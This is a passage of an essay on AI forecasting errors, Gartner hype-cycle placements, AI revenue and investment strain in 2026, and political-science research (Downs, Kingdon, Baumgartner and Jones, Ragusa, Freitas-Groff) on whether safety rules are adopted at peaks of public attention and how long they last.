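Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but some still fell far short. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI passed 32 percent a year early and was at 94 percent by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23 percent by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but the best model had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Most forecasters also thought AI would take until the end of 2026 to complete three-hour software tasks on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires success 80 percent of the time, but it did so in April.

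The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd himself had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

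Revenue also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by July the two companies were at $100 billion. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

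Todd gives two explanations for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A score that starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months will reach 64 percent after two and a half years. A forecaster who saw only the first step and assumed a gain of two points every six months would have predicted 12 percent.

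There are reasons to be careful with this result. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the finding suits him, although he counts his own forecasts among the failures. Several of the measures are closely related, because a model that improves at mathematics usually improves at programming too, so they amount to fewer independent tests than they seem to. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's revenue forecast may even prove too high. His median for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and the latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about half of that.

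So people underestimated the models but were about right on the wider economy. An investor who judged both correctly could still have lost money by overestimating the profits. Todd's scoring is strong evidence that expectations of capability were not inflated, but much weaker evidence about share prices.

### Where Gartner put AI

Gartner took a gloomier view over the same period, as its placements show.

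| Date | What Gartner placed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Generative AI for procurement | Peak |
| August 2024 | Cloud AI services | Trough |
| August 2024 | Generative AI in finance | Peak |
| August 2024 | Generative AI in general | Past the peak |
| July 2025 | Generative AI for procurement | Trough |
| August 2025 | Generative AI in general | Trough |
| August 2025 | AI agents | Peak |
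| January 2026 | AI in general | Trough, for the whole year |
| May 2026 | Generative AI applications, such as coding assistants | Slope |

On August 21, 2024, Gartner (2024) described generative AI as "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations", explaining that businesses were turning from excitement about the models to uses that made money. A day earlier, Gartner (2024) had put generative AI in finance at the peak. A year later, Gartner (2025) put generative AI as a whole in the trough and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, at the peak.

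AI's position in the cycle is less clear for 2026. In January, Gartner's John-David Lovelock put AI in the trough "throughout 2026", as he had predicted the previous May. But Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean outlet Digital Today, wrote that when Gartner assessed 30 generative AI technologies a few months later, it placed coding assistants and several other applications already on the slope, though none of the 30 had reached the plateau. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) predicted that assistants and applications would reach the plateau soon. It also quoted a Gartner analyst saying that generative AI was evolving at an unprecedented pace, "matched only by the surrounding hype", a description that doesn't fit well with a trough.

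At least one of Gartner's timetables was too fast. Gartner (2024) expected generative AI for procurement, meaning companies' purchasing from suppliers, to reach the plateau within two years. A year later, Gartner (2025) placed it in the trough, with many buyers reporting uneven returns. When the two years ended in July 2026, generative AI assistants and applications in general had still not reached the plateau.

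Gartner's placements look almost the opposite of the capability record, since generative AI was in the trough while the best FrontierMath score rose from 40 to 94 percent. The placements weren't wrong, because the corporate buyers whom Gartner advises were disappointed. BigDATAwire reported Gartner's finding that only 43 percent of organizations thought their data was ready for AI. In October 2026, just 3 percent said they had met their goals for productivity and savings (Moore, 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*). Gartner (2026) observed the same month that worries about generative AI had moved from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and paid off. A legislator can therefore use a Gartner trough to gauge how corporate customers feel, but it would have been a very poor guide to how capable the next models would be.

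### Investment and revenue at the end of 2026

Most recently, OpenAI's annualized revenue has flattened at about $50 billion. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that it had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters. The shortfall against OpenAI's internal target implies that the target was over $60 billion. The company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

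Annualized revenue is an unreliable measure. Companies typically extrapolate it from the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Two months without growth could reflect a change in how customers pay. OpenAI responded that its business was growing rapidly and that its annualized revenue from corporate customers had doubled in the third quarter.

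Much of the trouble seems to come from competition. Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one of them did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. Google's newest model was gaining users, and Amazon had just released a well-received model. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. On December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent, while Anthropic's were roughly flat and 45 percent above their offering price.

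Other warnings concern the whole industry. Gartner (2026) calculated in October that the owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. That is more than $2 trillion a year over four years, some forty times OpenAI's current revenue. If spending continues at its present pace, more than $3.5 trillion of it could be exposed to impairment, which is when owners must record in their accounts that equipment is worth less than they paid.

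These are serious signs of strain, but they don't yet amount to a downturn in AI investment. Share prices were turbulent for only two weeks, one company had only two flat months, and Gartner has raised its forecast for total spending.

### One curve or many

Different parts of AI have mostly not risen and fallen together, which makes it hard to place AI as a whole at one point on the hype cycle. In August 2024 Gartner placed some kinds of AI at the peak, others past it and others in the trough. In 2025 business customers were abandoning pilots while ChatGPT's audience doubled. In late 2026 OpenAI had trouble raising $20 billion just after investors had given Anthropic four times as much.

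A series of separate products, each with its own boom, fits these facts better. It also explains why the total can keep rising through repeated disappointments. Imagine that a new AI product appears every year, and that enthusiasm for each one is 20 in its first year, 100 in its second, 40 in its third, 10 in its fourth and nothing after that. From the fourth year on, the total is always

20 + 100 + 40 + 10 = 170.

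In this example, every product loses more than half its support the year after its peak, but total enthusiasm for AI does not fall as long as new products keep launching. If launches stop, the total drops to 150, then 50, then 10. This resembles the AI winter of the late 1980s, when expert systems disappointed their buyers and no other AI product was ready to sell. Since 2022, by contrast, chatbots, reasoning models and agents have followed one another quickly.

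The single-curve reading is more convincing for investment, because financing can collapse across the industry at once even when products have separate booms. The report about OpenAI's revenue pulled down other companies' shares because OpenAI is a large customer for chips and data centers. Quagliotto noted that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft earned most of their AI cloud revenue from AI labs and start-ups, some of which they had funded. A failure at one large company could therefore damage many others, even those whose products were selling well.

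### How a crash and fast progress can coincide

CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* describes real breakthroughs alongside inflated valuations, and there is no contradiction in that. Share prices depend on how fast investors think profits will grow. A standard formula for the price of a share is

price = next year's profit ÷ (r − g),

where r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the yearly growth they expect. With a profit of $1, a required return of 10 percent and expected growth of 6 percent, the share is worth 1 ÷ 0.04 = $25. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5 percent, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.05 = $20. The price has fallen by a fifth although nobody expects profits to shrink. AI companies' prices depend on much faster growth, so small revisions can move them even further.

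Technical progress can itself cause a downturn, as it did with DeepSeek. A cheaper way to build a good model hurts companies whose expected sales depended on the more expensive method.

Equipment also remains after the company that paid for it fails. If a data center's owner goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the building and chips to someone who will run them more cheaply. But AI chips lose their value within several years, so a crash would leave behind less durable assets than the railways or fiber-optic cables of earlier booms.

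A long enough slump would still slow research, because training better models takes a lot of computing power and investors pay for much of it. The effect would be delayed, since companies are spending money they have already raised. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to reports that Forlini cites and a source familiar with its finances. At that rate the money would last almost three years.

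## Whether rules are adopted when attention peaks

An investment boom does not by itself lead a legislature to consider a bill. If legislators respond to whatever is worrying the public, safety rules should come in waves that follow public concern more closely than hopes for the technology.

### How concern rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs set out the issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even a serious one, and that their concern goes through five stages:

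1. **Pre-problem.** A bad situation exists, and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when it does.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, bring the problem to everyone's notice. People are alarmed but also confident that society can solve it quickly.
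3. **Realizing the cost of significant progress.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the cause of the problem. Cars produce smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By this time another problem has usually reached the second stage.
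5. **Post-problem.** Concern settles at a low level, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought this attention could have lasting effects, because governments create agencies and programs while concern is high, and these "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded in 1964 to run President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. It still existed in 1972, and many of its programs had done well with far less money than it would have taken to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, but Head Start, one of the original programs, still provides preschool education to poor children.

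Downs's issue-attention cycle resembles Gartner's hype cycle in that both include a stage of excessive optimism. In Downs's second stage, the public is concerned about a problem and too optimistic about society's ability to fix it. People lose interest when the remedy turns out to cost too much. In the hype cycle, buyers are too optimistic about a product and lose hope when it disappoints them.

People can also stop talking about a problem without changing their minds about it. Downs's main case was the environment, and Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* later reviewed a decade of polls on it. Pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named as the country's biggest, but support for environmental protection had lasted.

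### New agencies and public concern

Downs relied on his own impressions and did not measure attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 changes to the organizations of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. A change meant that an organization was created, replaced by another with a similar task, or abolished without a replacement. Such changes often require a law and leave a dated record. A budget is a worse sign of political interest, because it can grow just because more people qualify for a benefit.

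Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1940s accounted for 61 percent of the changes in defense, and the 1970s for 67 percent of those in environmental policy. The pattern was weakest in natural resources, where the busiest decade had only 29 percent of the changes and an earlier one had 26 percent.

Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The answers covered twelve policy areas. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them, in the decade after in four, and before public concern in one, social welfare. If the peaks had been scattered at random over the five decades, only about 2.4 areas (12 ÷ 5) would have matched.

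The match is weaker for newly created organizations, the closest thing in these data to newly adopted rules. Their numbers peaked in the same decade as public concern in five areas, in a later decade in four and in an earlier one in three. Decades are also a very coarse measure. If concern peaked in 1969 and Congress founded an agency in 1970, the agency would count as a decade late. An agency founded nine years after the peak could count as simultaneous.

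Peters and Hogwood also tested Downs's claim that a problem gets more attention after its peak than before it. They reported that in five policy areas activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. This is weaker evidence that rules last than it seems, because activity includes abolishing agencies, so a decade in which many were abolished would count as active. The federal government was also growing throughout the period, which would tend to raise later figures in any area, and five areas is a very small sample.

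Another difficulty is that the periods differ in length. The data for the 1930s begin in 1933, but the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, so the last period is almost twice as long as the first. Dividing the published counts by the number of years gives a more mixed result. The table leaves out education, one of the five areas, because its activity peaked in the 1970s and there is no later period to compare. It adds housing, which peaked in the 1940s.

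| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity was higher after the peak in three areas and lower in two. It is hard to generalize from this, but the government did not lose interest entirely in any of the five.

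Much of the later activity replaced what the government had built in a hurry. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood thought that governments inevitably make mistakes when they do a great deal quickly, and then have to find a better arrangement. They also noticed that Downs's third stage is ambiguous, because the public may discover the cost of solving a problem either before or after a law passes. If the discovery comes after, an agency already exists, and its staff and clients will resist losing it.

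### Why change comes in bursts

Attention often produces no law. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this with the idea of a policy window, a short period in which a normally blocked proposal can pass. This requires a problem that people are paying attention to, a workable solution, and politicians with a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called these the problem, policy and politics streams because they develop separately and only sometimes come together.

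Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before the problem gets attention. Many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. According to the summary in the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window can open because of a new problem, a change of government or a change in the national mood. It can close because the crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single proposal emerges. Some of these events, such as elections, are predictable, but many are not.

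A made-up example shows how much preparation could matter. Suppose that in any given year there is a 30 percent chance of high public concern, a 50 percent chance that a workable bill exists, and a 40 percent chance that the people in power want to act. If the three are independent, the chance that they coincide is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

Advocates who always keep a bill ready raise the chance of adoption to 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent without changing anyone's opinion. But public concern and political willingness are not independent, because politicians become more willing to act when voters are worried. If high concern raises the chance that politicians are willing to act from 40 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption with a bill ready is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent.

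Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a broader account called punctuated equilibrium, in which policy stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. A government faces thousands of issues and leaves most of them to small groups of specialist officials, legislators and lobbyists, who bargain with one another and make minor adjustments. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time. When either takes up an issue, people who had no part in the old bargain get involved, and they usually want to change it.

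Attention can then reinforce itself. Politicians talk about an issue because the public is worried, which makes the public worry more. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this to people buying a stock because its price is rising. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, give the example of crime in the late 1960s. Press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem all rose together, then diverged after 1968. Congress passed a major crime law that year, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

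Federal budgets show the same unevenness. Baumgartner and colleagues found that yearly changes in 60 categories of spending from 1947 to 2003 included more tiny and enormous changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve would. They liken this to dropping grains of sand on a pile, where most grains do nothing and one occasionally starts a landslide. If this is right, the size of an event is a poor guide to the size of the response, since a small scandal may set off a reform after years of accumulating pressure. The theory therefore predicts bursts of change but gives little help in predicting when they will happen. Major changes rarely happen unless an issue reaches the top of the agenda, though reaching it doesn't guarantee one.

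Both Downs's cycle and punctuated equilibrium grew out of American cases, and Canadian evidence has supported them less. In a 1997 paper, Michael Howlett tested the two models on nuclear energy and acid rain in Canada between 1977 and 1992, and found little support for either. Stuart Soroka objected to his data, statistics and reading of the theories, and Howlett replied in 1999. Two issues over 15 years can't refute a general theory, particularly one about changes that may come decades apart. Still, public alarm may matter less in Canada than in the United States, because a prime minister with a parliamentary majority has much more control over what the legislature discusses than an American president has.

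### Enthusiasm and alarm

A technology can dominate the news because people love it or because they fear it, and the two kinds of attention lead to very different laws. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) distinguish a "wave of enthusiasm" from a "wave of criticism". In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter", and in 1957 the Department of Agriculture persuaded people that it could eradicate the fire ant by spraying pesticide over nearly the whole South. Two decades later, the public associated nuclear power with danger and pesticides with cancer.

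Governments were also active during the period of enthusiasm, but mostly in support of the industry. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes how officials excited about nuclear power built institutions to support it and left the details to the industry, the Atomic Energy Commission and a few friendly congressional committees. Safety received serious scrutiny only from the late 1960s, when environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists took their objections to licensing hearings and other parts of Congress. By the time the public had turned against nuclear power, the policy was too far advanced to reverse easily. A count of new laws and agencies would show a peak in both periods, although the early ones helped the industry grow and the later ones restrained it.

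Financial regulation provides the longest record of rules adopted in response to alarm. Banner (1997), in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, reviewed 300 years of rules on trading shares and government debt in England and the United States. Crashes usually led to new regulation, but new technology did not, even though traders were among the first users of the telegraph and the telephone. Every securities regulation that Parliament passed or considered in the 18th century came immediately after a sustained fall in prices. New York passed its 1792 law after a crash that year, and Congress passed the major securities acts of the 1930s after the crash of 1929.

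Banner explains this by changes in the opposition to regulation. Suspicion of speculators has been constant since the 1690s, when critics complained that they produced nothing and cheated honest people. While prices are rising, many people are making money and oppose restrictions on trading. When prices fall, much of that opposition disappears, and some of the market's defenders become critics. He calls this a general trend and not a rule, since some crashes brought no regulation and some regulation came without a crash.

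The money for enforcement follows a similar pattern. Lohse and Thomann (2014), in *Are Bad Times Good News for the Securities and Exchange Commission?*, compared stock market returns with the budget of the main US securities regulator, the SEC, from the 1940s to 2007. They measured the budget per company listed on the New York Stock Exchange and removed its long-term growth. Their estimate can be written as

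S(this year) = 0.015 + 0.86 × S(last year) − 0.23 × R(last year),

where S is the logarithm of the budget relative to its trend and R is the return on shares after inflation. Compared with a year in which shares return nothing, a loss of 20 percent raises the next year's budget by 0.23 × 0.20 = 0.046, or nearly 5 percent. The 0.86 means that most of the increase carries over from one year to the next, but about half has gone within five years. A strong market has the opposite effect. Some economists think that companies commit more fraud during booms, in which case the SEC tends to lose money just when it has more to do.

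Hail's *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* adds evidence from outside the United States and Britain, covering 26 countries over more than 200 years and over 2,000 episodes of corporate scandal. Scandals helped to forecast new regulation, as the crash theory would suggest, but regulation also helped to forecast new scandals. Perhaps companies found ways around the new rules, or perhaps the rules exposed misconduct that had gone unnoticed. This kind of forecasting can't show which of these happened.

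Major American financial laws between 1913 and 2020 came out of close elections, a pandemic and a bank merger as well as crises. Their supporters formed temporary coalitions that changed the bills substantially, and it would have been nearly impossible to predict which events would lead to a law. The merger, between Citicorp and the insurance group Travelers in 1998, is an exception to Banner's trend. It came during the dot-com boom, and the following year Congress removed the main legal barriers between commercial banks, investment banks and insurers. The boom therefore produced a major financial law without a crash, but the law loosened the rules, which fits Banner's explanation quite well.

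### Hope and fear about AI

In the stock market, enthusiasm and alarm usually come at different times, with a crash in between. AI is unusual because one belief can cause both, so hope and fear may well rise together when expectations of AI rise. An investor who expects AI to do most office work will want to buy shares in the companies building it, while an office worker who expects the same has reason to worry. People who think AI could become dangerous generally also think it will become very capable.

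Polls suggest that public concern about AI rose around the release of ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether they are more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent in August 2023. AI researchers' expectations also rose sharply between their 2022 and 2023 surveys.

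After 2023, Americans' attention to AI kept growing, but their concern levelled off. By 2025, many more adults had heard a lot about AI, while 50 percent were more concerned than excited, a slightly smaller share than in 2023. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned, so the AI boom has mainly been a period of alarm for the American public.

In results that Pew published in April 2025, 47 percent of the AI experts it surveyed were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 percent of the public. Legislators hear from both groups, but experts and companies have much better access to them. But majorities of both the public (58 percent) and the experts (56 percent) worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

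The public can support rules without pressing politicians to pass them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Yet very few people named AI when Gallup asked that year about the country's most important problem, so a politician who ignored AI risked little at the next election. Peters and Hogwood used the same question to measure public concern, and by that measure AI in 2025 had not reached the kind of peak at which Downs's theory would predict major legislation.

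State legislatures nonetheless passed many AI laws. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 49 state laws related to AI in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which counts differently, found that every state considered AI bills in 2025 and that 38 of them adopted about 100 measures. Many dealt with narrow subjects such as faked images of real people, so these totals are weak evidence of how often states adopt safety rules for the most capable models. The rise in state laws fits the idea that legislation follows attention, but attention hasn't yet fallen for long enough to show whether lawmaking would fall with it.

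Congress responded to AI with both alarm and enthusiasm. In May 2023, Sam Altman told senators that his industry needed regulation and suggested licensing the most powerful models. That autumn, the Senate held a series of private forums with experts and executives. The four senators who led the forums published a plan in May 2024 that discussed many risks, but its most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year in government spending on AI research. This spending would promote the technology, much as official enthusiasm had once helped nuclear power.

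Governments also changed how they talked about AI. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. At its successor in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about safety. AI was getting more attention by then, so a count of articles or speeches would not have shown the change. An advocate who waited for attention to peak could therefore find that the politicians paying attention were now mostly interested in growth.

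AI only partly meets Downs's conditions for a problem that will go through his cycle. He thought such problems hurt a minority much more than the majority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI arguably meets the first two, since its harms so far have fallen on relatively few people and its benefits go to millions of users and some powerful companies. But new models keep making news, so public interest may last longer than it did for poverty or smog.

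A downturn's effect on lawmakers' interest would depend on whether it lowered expectations of the technology or only share prices. If people came to believe that AI would never be very capable, they would have less reason to fear it, and demand for safety rules would probably weaken. A crash in AI shares while the models kept improving could have the opposite effect. On Banner's account, people who had been making money from the boom would stop opposing regulation, while the reasons for fear would remain. The laws that followed might still do little for AI safety, because angry investors want honest accounting and protection from fraud. Advocates of model testing would have to persuade legislators that a financial crash was also a reason to regulate the models.

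## How long rules last after attention fades

Downs thought that programs created at a peak of public concern usually outlast that concern. The popular argument about AI rests on the opposite assumption, that governments undo the rules they passed. Researchers have tested this mostly by studying repeals, which leave a dated record. Erosion is harder to count because the law stays on the books, so most of the evidence for it comes from histories of particular laws, especially in finance.

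### The hazard of repeal

Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist, searched legal records for repeals of provisions in landmark American laws passed between 1951 and 2006. He explained the results in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). The chance that a two-year Congress would repeal a law that had survived so far rose for about ten years after enactment and then declined steadily. The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*, which uses the same chart, puts that chance at 4 percent after about 40 years.

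A new law is therefore less likely to be repealed in its first few years than later in the decade. One likely reason is that the party that passed it often still holds the presidency or part of Congress. Ragusa estimated that the risk of repeal is 25 percent lower under divided government, and 20 percent lower when the party that passed the law still controls at least one chamber.

These figures overstate how often whole laws disappear, because Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed even one provision. In 2010 he applied his model to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, which Republicans had promised to repeal. If they won only the House that year, he put the chance of some repeal in the next Congress at 52 percent. He attributed the size of this estimate mainly to the length of the law, which he guessed had 1,300 provisions. If each provision faced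 the same independent risk, a risk of only about 1 in 1,800 would be enough:

1 − (1 − 1/1,800)^1,300 ≈ 0.51.

Republicans did win only the House. In April 2011, Congress repealed a tax-reporting requirement that Ragusa had mentioned as a candidate. It repealed three of the Affordable Care Act's taxes in December 2019, during the fifth Congress after the one that passed the law, which is when his chart would put the risk of repeal highest. But the law's insurance subsidies and its ban on refusing people who are already ill survived. Ragusa's method would count the law as repealed, although millions of people still get their insurance through it.

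### From a yearly hazard to a chance of survival

To find the chance that a law lasts ten years, multiply its chances of getting through each year. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on, then

chance of surviving ten years = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h₁₀).

The following illustration uses invented hazards with roughly the shape Ragusa found. The hazard starts at 0.5 percent and rises by half a percentage point a year to 5 percent in year 10. It then falls at the same rate to 0.5 percent in year 19 and stays there.

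| Year | Hazard in that year | Chance the law is still in force at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 92.7% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 75.6% |
| 15 | 2.5% | 63.2% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 59.8% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 54.1% |

About three in four of these laws survive ten years. Someone who checked after five years would find nearly all of them in force and might conclude that the danger had passed, when most of it was still to come. But a law that has lasted 20 years has a 90 percent chance (54.1 ÷ 59.8) of lasting another 20.

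The falling part of the curve has two possible explanations. Ragusa's is entrenchment, in which people and companies come to depend on a law and resist losing it. The other is sorting, in which Congress repeals the weak laws early and leaves the strong ones. Suppose half of all laws have a constant 10 percent chance of repeal each year and the other half have a constant 1 percent chance. The average chance starts at 5.5 percent, but after 20 years most of the weak laws are gone and the average for the survivors is about 2.2 percent, even though no individual law has become safer. If sorting is the main explanation, advocates gain little by merely getting a badly supported law through its first decade.

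### Who repeals laws

Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later compiled a longer record in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015). No government publication lists repeals, so they searched old newspapers and reference books for major ones between 1877 and 2012. They counted 89, or about 1.3 per Congress. Because newspapers were one of their main sources, they probably missed repeals that few people noticed.

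The repeals came in bursts. According to *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015), they were most likely when the majority party was united and had recently won power after a long time in opposition. For the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, a moderately large increase in unity (one standard deviation) roughly tripled the predicted probability of repeal, raising it by 208 percent. For a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. Tax laws and laws passed for a war were also more likely to be repealed than other laws.

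Party politics mattered much more in decisions to repeal laws than whether a law was working. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, a 2025 essay based on a book with Birkhead, reports little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix problems. Repeal is difficult, he explains, because the supporters of a new bill can add something for each wavering member, but a repeal offers only a choice between the present law and whatever came before it. The party that passed the law will also defend it as part of its reputation. In 60 years of congressional bills, repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals.

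Ragusa used these findings to forecast what the Republicans would do after winning the presidency and both chambers in 2024. He expected only minor repeals compared with what they had promised. They were united, but they had not been out of power for long, since they had held full control six years earlier and already had a majority in the House. He thought two 2022 laws had a good chance of surviving: the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidizes clean energy. Both sent money to Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leader not to repeal the energy tax credits prematurely.

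The forecast was about half right. In July 2025, Congress passed a large tax and spending law that left the CHIPS Act in place and raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. The law also kept the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but added work requirements for many of the adults covered. The clean energy subsidies did much worse. The law ended the credit for new electric cars that September and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects. Republicans could pass the law without any Democratic votes because a budget procedure lets the Senate change taxes and spending by a simple majority. That procedure is much harder to use against a rule that only regulates companies.

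Ragusa also predicted that if the two laws survived this Congress, the probability of repeal would drop dramatically from 2027. This doesn't follow from his earlier results, because the laws will be only about five years old in 2027, and in his 2010 chart the risk of repeal keeps rising until year ten.

Public indifference does not seem to cause repeal, and may even prevent it. In 2010, Ragusa wrote that one obstacle to repealing the Affordable Care Act was the small share of Americans who called health care the country's most important problem. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures passed by Congress: those against Prohibition, a 1947 labor law and the Affordable Care Act. Newspapers covered all three heavily, but partly because of the drives themselves, so the coverage isn't evidence that attention caused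 them. All three involved intense and lasting conflict, yet only the campaign against Prohibition succeeded. A fall in the public's interest in AI would not by itself give Congress a reason to spend its limited time repealing AI laws.

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

How long a law lasts doesn't show how much difference it made to pass it. A popular policy might stay in force for a century, but if it had failed the first time, the legislature might have adopted it two years later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to measure the difference using more than 800 state policies that American voters have narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900, and summarized the results online in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023).

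Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which here means comparing policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed. A policy that wins 50.5 percent of the vote takes effect while one that wins 49.5 percent does not, although the two are almost equally popular. Bad weather or a stronger candidate elsewhere on the ballot could have reversed either result. If, across enough votes, the narrow winners and losers are alike on average in every other way, any later difference between the groups must come from passing. He used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold and checked which policies were in force in later decades.

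Passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually passed did so in the first few years or decades, and the gap hardly closed after that.

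If the gap stayed at 40 percentage points for a century, passing a policy would add an average of 0.4 × 100 = 40 years in force during that century. The real gap was larger in the early years, which made the total larger. Freitas-Groff's best guess is at least 100 extra years, but this requires extrapolating beyond the period he observed. One reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that a policy's yearly benefits may shrink over time, for example because people would have solved the problem in another way. Freitas-Groff called this a good point and said he could see using 50 to 100 years instead.

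Advocates who lose narrowly often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to local votes on preserving land. Places where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average.

Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to fading interest. A policy usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Afterwards most people stop thinking about it, so few bother to repeal it if it passed or revive it if it failed. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds, or that passing a policy increased support for it over time. That conflicts with Ragusa's idea of entrenchment, although more people may come to depend on a large federal program than on the result of a typical state referendum.

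This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI safety rules to last, but a technical rule differs from the typical referendum in several ways. Freitas-Groff found less persistence for policies that affected more people directly or had more news coverage before the election campaign. Most companies would probably keep paying attention to a rule that delayed their best product. He also found hints of less persistence where there was more room for negotiation. In Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, so passing them the first time would have made less difference. A testing requirement has many details to negotiate, such as which models it covers and how long companies have to comply. When asked about federal regulations, Freitas-Groff guessed that the pattern would be broadly similar, but that the rule would be more likely to end up weaker.

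Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as in force if some version of it was still law. That works well for a ban on a farming practice, which means much the same after 50 years. But an AI rule could remain law while its regulator lost most of its staff, or while companies moved to a kind of model that the text didn't cover. He suggested that technology might end a policy's usefulness before politics did.

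### Two accounts of what follows a crisis

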